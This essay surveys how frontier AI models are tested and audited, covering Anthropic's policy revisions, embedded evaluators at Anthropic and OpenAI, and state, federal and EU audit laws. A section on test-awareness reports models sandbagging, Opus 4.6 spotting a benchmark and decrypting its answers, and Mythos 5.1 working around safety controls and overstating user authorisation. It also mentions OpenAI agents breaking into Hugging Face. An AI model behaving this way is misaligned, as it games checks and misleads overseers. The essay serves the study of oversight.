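Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and tested again. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the whole document and set out capability thresholds and the matching precautions as recommendations for the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it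 lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the change that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It committed in the new version to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections.

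The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged in its public log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but wrote in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's process for reaching such decisions "is breaking down".

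Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new risk reports but told Time he worried that, without the fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that made Anthropic stop. A more basic objection is that Anthropic has withdrawn the pledge for the situation where it mattered most, when pausing would make the company fall behind its competitors.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is still serious. Unionised textile mills faced the same difficulty when they had to match the workloads of mills without unions. But if competition can force a company to abandon its own standard, others cannot rely on that standard when competition is strongest.

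Smaller revisions raise the same problem. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It reasonably argued that rushed tests are worse, but it was extending a deadline it had missed. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it judged that a new model, Mythos 5, had not crossed the threshold. The timing does not prove that Anthropic loosened the definition to suit the model, but it raises a suspicion that would not arise if an outside body had to approve the threshold.

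Anthropic has given up a little of this control. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. The trust is part of Anthropic's governance, so this check is weaker than review by a body the company did not create.

### Why developers test their own models

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test a model throughout its training and use versions that outsiders rarely see. For example, Anthropic's biology experts mostly worked with a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A company has to guard such a version carefully, because giving more people access makes a leak more likely.

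Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to be as harmful as possible to learn how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies could have run the experiment, so outsiders reviewed the method and results instead. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

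Outside testing can also take longer than the gap between releases. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and an outside team that needed two months for a thorough study would have finished after both models were in use.

A company should not publish a detailed account of how its model helped an expert plan an attack, but secrecy also protects weak tests from criticism, as it protected Bedaux's rest formula. Readers cannot easily tell whether secrecy is preventing harm or hiding a weak test.

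### The conflict of interest

A developer earns money from a model only by releasing it, and a delay may help a competitor. These incentives can affect the outcome even if nobody falsifies a result. When the evidence is mixed, as it was for CB-2, a developer can honestly give more weight to the evidence that supports release.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows why outsiders may want more than a company's word. UK AISI found a way around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public was relying on "a private company grading its own homework", though it acknowledged that the safeguards might work perfectly well.

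Developers sometimes act against their immediate interest. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and Anthropic published the planning exercise even though the exercise weakened the case for its CB-2 finding. A company may also gain by exaggerating a danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described warnings about Anthropic's Mythos model as "incredible marketing", though he was talking about a competitor. An outsider could help correct a bias toward either understating or exaggerating danger.

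### What invited outsiders added

The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for outside testers. In confirmation, they check the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or examining whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. In robustness testing, they use their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

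The roles outsiders play in these tests differ in how far they let them challenge the company. SecureBio wrote virology questions that improved Anthropic's test, but it had no say in the CB-2 decision as a result. A reviewer who examines the company's reasoning can disagree with it. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, after Anthropic had shown it an unredacted copy.

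METR's test of Opus 5.5 was much more limited. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, through the same kind of online interface customers use, and gave it five tasks. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text. A test this short may find a serious problem, but finding nothing is weak evidence that none exists. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledges current tests cannot find every possible failure before release.

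Outside testers' contracts can also restrict what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay its testers and never makes payment depend on their results, but it treats anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. Testers also need OpenAI's approval to publish, which METR got for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes. Which company's models did better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer, and each company had trained its models according to its own view of that question.

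A rival has the skill to test a model and little commercial reason to be lenient. But when two companies test each other's models, each may go easy on the other because the other is about to publish a report on its models. The 2025 exchange also covered models that were already on sale, so it could not affect the decision to release them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which METR assessed four companies instead of a single new model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to veto the public report that METR wrote.

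This arrangement gave METR more editorial freedom than its usual agreements, but the companies kept considerable power. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without the public knowing, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR noted this only when it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions.

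METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies, which give it access, had influenced which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its findings, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An arbitrator who wants to be rehired has a similar motive but has to satisfy both the employer and the union, whereas METR's access depended only on the companies it was assessing.

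### When a model recognises the test

All these testers assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in real use. If a model can tell the difference, the results may show only how it behaves when tested. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when a model detects a test and hides its abilities or deliberately does badly. The spot-welder did much the same when he took the long way round while the engineer timed him.

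If a model exceeds its authority in 5% of real jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, a tester will record violations in only 1% of tests. This is true whether the tester works for the developer, a rival or a government. Repeating the test will make the figure more precise, but it will still be about 1%.

An improved score on a safety test is harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 in one of Anthropic's tests. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the model behaves better or is better at noticing tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

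Apollo Research, an outside tester that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Their outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that on two of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers. That is about 0.16% of the questions, but it counts only the cases in which the model used this knowledge to get the answer. A model can recognise a test without saying so or visibly acting on it.

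Testers can make their tests look more like real work, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. Reading the reasoning may become less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Watching a model at work avoids the problem better, for the same reason that the unannounced backchecks worked in Gujarat. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models and caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In some of these cases, the model overstated what a user had authorised. An outsider with ten days of customer-style access cannot see the records from this monitoring.

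## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could see internal records that METR did not get during its ten days with Opus 5.5. There was no accepted standard for how much they should see or what they could publish, so each group had to negotiate terms with the company it was about to examine.

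Some evaluators already thought testing a model just before release was too late, because a company's own staff use the model before customers do and it can cause harm then. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," said Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

The closest precedent was an investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three people from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, examine its internal records. METR's *Featured Research* lists the resulting report, dated 26 August, as a "brief independent investigation".

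The investigators' visit was planned for two days but grew to six days over three visits, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan they would have drawn their conclusions without the fuller set.

The material was also too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

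METR took no payment. OpenAI redacted non-public information and commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. OpenAI could therefore benefit from gentler wording without asking for it.

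### The September pledges and Accenture

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also embed evaluators, with "employee-like access", and the company later said that they should have "editorial independence".

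Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety checks (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Both companies were expected to sell shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. A company can invite scrutiny for selfish reasons and still submit to it, so the terms it agrees to are better evidence of whether it will submit than its motives are.

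Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would lead a team that tested models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The agreement was not exclusive. Its details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

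Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, although it said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. They wrote that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

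The best argument for choosing Accenture is its size. Accenture reports having about 799,000 people and annual revenue of about $70 billion, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about 0.3% of the firm's revenue each year. Accenture could afford to lose that contract after an unfavourable report, but the loss might be much harder for Faculty, which does the work.

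### Bargaining over publication

On 5 October, despite the promise of editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking contracts that gave them strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one person.

Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It usually redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

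A company without the right to approve an evaluator's report can still control much of it if the company decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one contract that let an AI company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Such terms are common in technology companies' contracts, but a report on a dangerous model may depend on that information.

METR published its own position on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to separate proposals on what evaluators should study, including whether training hides evidence of worse behaviour, whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

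### METR and the three tiers at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the next day that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic could require narrowly defined redactions but could not veto METR's findings, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. METR could publicly question a redaction if it did not reveal the withheld information. Anthropic said METR would not need prior approval to publish, according to another Reuters report, carried by CNA.

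These were the best terms in a system of three tiers that Anthropic was developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio started in the first tier, where it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

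It makes sense to start a new evaluator on a small job, because a company cannot take back a leaked secret. But Anthropic, which SecureBio is reviewing, will also decide whether to promote SecureBio to a higher tier. SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid a quarrel, and Anthropic can block reports from evaluators in SecureBio's current tier.

METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill, though less directly. It takes no payment from AI companies and planned to use its own money for the work at Anthropic, but it relies on developers for access and free computing. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, unlike the plants under Gujarat's new system.

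In early November METR published an assessment of how much using AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The assessment alarmed some people in the field and prompted calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR could therefore publish findings with political consequences, but this was not a very hard test of Anthropic's tolerance because the company had itself warned about the pace of AI development and asked for regulation.

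### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners. Apollo Research would look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce would examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. METR would study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire, which analyses the computations inside a model, would help monitor training and find faults.

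Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role was closer to that of a contractor. Its findings were mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it would also publish some. Mowshowitz cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

The other agreements differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic:

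| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Under way by 15 October | Four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Agreed models, data and periods | Model versions and records from that run | A few models, selected tests and many records |
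| Payment | None | — | None | None, but OpenAI supplies computing and workspace |
| Approval of staff | — | — | — | OpenAI approves each person |
| Who chooses the questions | METR controls methods and criteria | The parties agreed four claims to test | METR sets priorities within the run | The parties agreed the subject, and Transluce may add tests |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
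| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports | — | Transluce controls the text, but not results on internal-only models |
| Escalation | METR may dispute redactions publicly | — | — | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

OpenAI announced its partners together but gave them different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce negotiated its access and can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

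### Choosing what to investigate and what to publish

METR's agreement lets it change direction during the work, but only within the training run OpenAI chose and the access the two sides have agreed on. If METR begins by looking for false reports of finished tasks and then notices signs that the model is hiding failed attempts, it can drop the original plan and design new searches and experiments to investigate. But if the same problem seems to start in an earlier training run, METR will need OpenAI's permission to look there.

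Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including the model's unedited reasoning, but cannot publish results about it. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss 5% of deceptive answers from a released model and 30% from an internal one. Its public report could include only the 5% figure. Readers might reasonably conclude that the tests work well, without knowing that they miss far more deceptive answers from the model OpenAI's staff use.

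Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent, so the committee would see both figures. OpenAI can also argue that competitors would learn what it is working on from results on an internal model, and that customers may never use that model. Those reasons are weaker when the risk comes from internal use, as Hobbhahn argues it often does. People outside the company may then be exposed to a danger that only the evaluator and OpenAI know about.

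Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will examine training, tests and internal use at OpenAI, and that the team may explain its working conditions publicly. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule guards against reporting one employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep damaging testimony out of a report when the employee is the only source. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

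### Trade secrets and leaks

The companies told evaluators they feared embedded staff would take what they learned to a rival. A researcher who spends months beside a training team could remember a useful technique without copying any document. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

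The second idea is reasonable but would strain METR. Its six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its full-time staff, and it would need a separate team for OpenAI. Having company staff watch the evaluators would be worse for the investigation, because employees may say less in front of a colleague.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent design change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before writing down each piece of their reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may make their reasoning harder to monitor. A competitor would want to know how it works. An evaluator who could not mention such a change might report that monitoring had become less reliable without being able to explain why.

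A better approach than full publication or a general ban on confidential material would be for the evaluator to state the conclusion, say that it rests on withheld evidence, and show that evidence to somebody outside the company's management. Transluce's agreement comes fairly close to this for released models. Its weakness is that the people who see the full report sit on a board committee at the organisation that controls OpenAI.

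### Whether OpenAI met Altman's pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers said in November that the new agreements did not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work.

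Apollo's access to OpenAI employees is particularly narrow. OpenAI chooses which ones Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it is technically impractical, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information might look bad.

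OpenAI argues that the evaluators can see much of what matters. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator studying one set of tests may not need an employee's full access. OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

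Transluce is best placed to judge whether the access is like an employee's, because it accepted OpenAI's terms and knows them. It wrote that its access "is not comparable to" either "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz, who praised OpenAI's choice of partners and called the investigations valuable, also concluded that the company had not met the pledge. OpenAI's work with these partners was therefore useful, but as of late November it fell short of what Altman had promised.

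OpenAI could still keep the promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. But the plan also means Transluce will write its first report while hoping to be invited back, much like the Italian auditors who could win a second term.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while these agreements were still under negotiation. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), both men linked their dismissals to their communication with outside evaluators.

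Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company information. He denied doing so. Korbak, whose job included talking to METR, said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with it, and that he received no details and nothing in writing.

Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

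OpenAI said it had dismissed all three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, OpenAI said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company referred to a further breach of trust that the employees' statements had not mentioned.

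The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. All three had criticised OpenAI or the direction of AI development, and a company that wanted to punish them for it would have a reason to give another explanation. But people who work closely with evaluators have more chances to share something they shouldn't, and an employer may have a legitimate reason not to describe a leak in public.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

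His other fear was that colleagues would stop talking to evaluators. He said that some were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Their fear could weaken an investigation even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, because employees can tell evaluators which records to ask for and what those records leave out. If employees who are not on OpenAI's approved list approach Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing therefore cannot safely start with Apollo. METR's October proposal for private interviews would deal with this, provided OpenAI did not choose everyone METR could interview.

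### Minimum conditions written by evaluators

Evaluators have also tried to set a common standard for their own working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair works at Transluce, publishes a list of "minimum operating conditions" called AEF-1. An evaluator who adopts it answers questions about access and conflicts of interest, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the findings. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily, and Transluce will use it for its report on OpenAI.

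OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. In its AEF-1 disclosure, SecureBio noted that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers who saw only the results would not have known how little time SecureBio had.

The METR and Redwood team spent only six days on site, while Transluce's six weeks come to about 30 working days before subtracting holidays. Transluce's time is enough by the AEF-1 measure, but it does not make up for the results Transluce cannot publish.

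Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and they have an interest in getting more time and access. Twenty business days is longer than the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Embedded evaluators could ease the conflict by starting during training, so a company would not have to hold back a finished model while the evaluators learned how it worked.

AEF-1's main weakness is that it lets evaluators accept worse conditions as long as they disclose them. A union with a standard contract can tell its members not to work for less, but SecureBio still tested Astra in four days. If SecureBio had refused, OpenAI could have released the model without its test or asked another evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thought changing this would take a law requiring outside evaluations and specifying how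 extensive they must be.

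## Laws that require or license outside AI auditors

Illinois has passed the law closest to the one Kokotajlo described. From 2028, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits.

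Most other American lawmakers who have acted on AI auditing have chosen to license or register auditors without requiring anyone to use them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists eight enacted or proposed measures. Several concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies licensed or designated to check AI systems against stated requirements.

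| Measure | Who must be audited | Who may audit | Who pays | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest developers, yearly from 2028 | Any competent body without a financial interest in the developer | The developer | The developer, on topics listed in the law |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs the state designates | The assessed company may | IVOs propose methods, and the state vets them |
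| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five IVOs the state selects | — | The state |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Largest developers, twice a year | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | — | A federal centre would develop standards |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | — | Experts wrote the code, and developers set their own risk limits |

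### What an Illinois auditor will check

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they define their capability thresholds. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

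Suppose a company promises in its framework to delay any model that gives useful help with more than 5% of the dangerous biology questions in its test. The auditor can check that staff ran the test, that the result was 3% and that the right executive approved the release. The Act does not require the auditor to say whether 5% is too high or the questions are too easy. If the company raises the limit to 10%, it has 30 days to publish the change and a justification, and the next auditor will use the new limit. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have revised its CB-2 threshold two weeks before judging that Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

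The penalties also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks rather than precise ones, because the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a developer first breaks its own framework and up to $3 million for each later violation. Even $3 million, though, is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers.

Still, checking whether a company keeps its promises is useful. Outsiders have to take most system cards on trust, and an auditor with access to internal records could find that a company skipped a test or left a safeguard switched off. The Act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If lawmakers had written the thresholds into the statute, those thresholds might have been out of date before the first audit.

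The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot make the payment depend on the result. Gujarat's old system shows why this may not be enough, since an auditor can be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The Act also bars either party from having a "financial interest" in the other but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether Accenture, which has a deal to promote Anthropic's products, could be Anthropic's auditor.

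Auditors will have stronger access rights than Transluce negotiated at OpenAI. They are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act provides no quick way to settle a dispute over what is reasonably necessary.

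The company publishes the finished report after making its own redactions, which it must describe and justify. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside auditors, so staff who report to an auditor may have less protection than staff who report to the Attorney General.

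The Act does not require companies to wait for an audit before releasing a model. A company that launches a model every few weeks could release and replace several between yearly audits.

AI companies had some influence on these rules. According to the Daily Herald, legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets, and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. The Senate then passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

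### Voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide how to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant is free from the assessed company's control. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge that company market rates but may not tie its fee to the result.

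To help it identify standards, the agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups resemble the computer makers' council, except that the agency makes the final decision. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, as the source of that version.

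Fathom also ran a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, in which 56% of Americans said they would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. This suggests that many people would prefer outside experts to the companies, but Fathom has a stake in the result.

No developer in California has to hire an IVO. A developer might choose to because, if someone sues over harm caused by its model, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard. The audit does not decide the case. The scheme is weak because companies that expect a bad result can decline to be audited. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029. The register may help a customer find an auditor, but it does not require developers to accept an audit.

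Connecticut enacted a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies that pass can use the verification as evidence in civil cases. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would leave more of the standard to the auditor by letting each licensed IVO choose which risks to assess. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs are feasible and useful.

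### Federal bills and the White House Accord

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues listed it as not yet enacted in October. It would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed through the Department of Commerce. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, would develop evaluation methods and standards.

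A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have the federal government license IVOs. Developers would hire the IVOs themselves (DLA Piper, 2026), so the draft keeps the tie between auditor and client that Gujarat removed. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity might attract firms to risky work, but it would also protect an auditor who carelessly missed a danger.

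The draft would override some state AI laws. Illinois already allows for a federal system, but only if that system includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A federal law that overrode the Illinois Act would not have to meet that condition.

The main federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues consider it self-regulation and warn that it could make independent verification less meaningful.

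### Europe's code and the Commission's own tests

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses this risk. Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code. About 1,000 participants, including AI companies, commented on it, but the experts decided what to write. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

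The code expects a signatory to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to its own tests. The signatory can skip this if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The signatory makes that judgement first, much as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. A signatory can also proceed without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified to appoint, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The requirement would therefore be weaker if many companies needed evaluators at once and there were too few.

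Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and evaluate models itself. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

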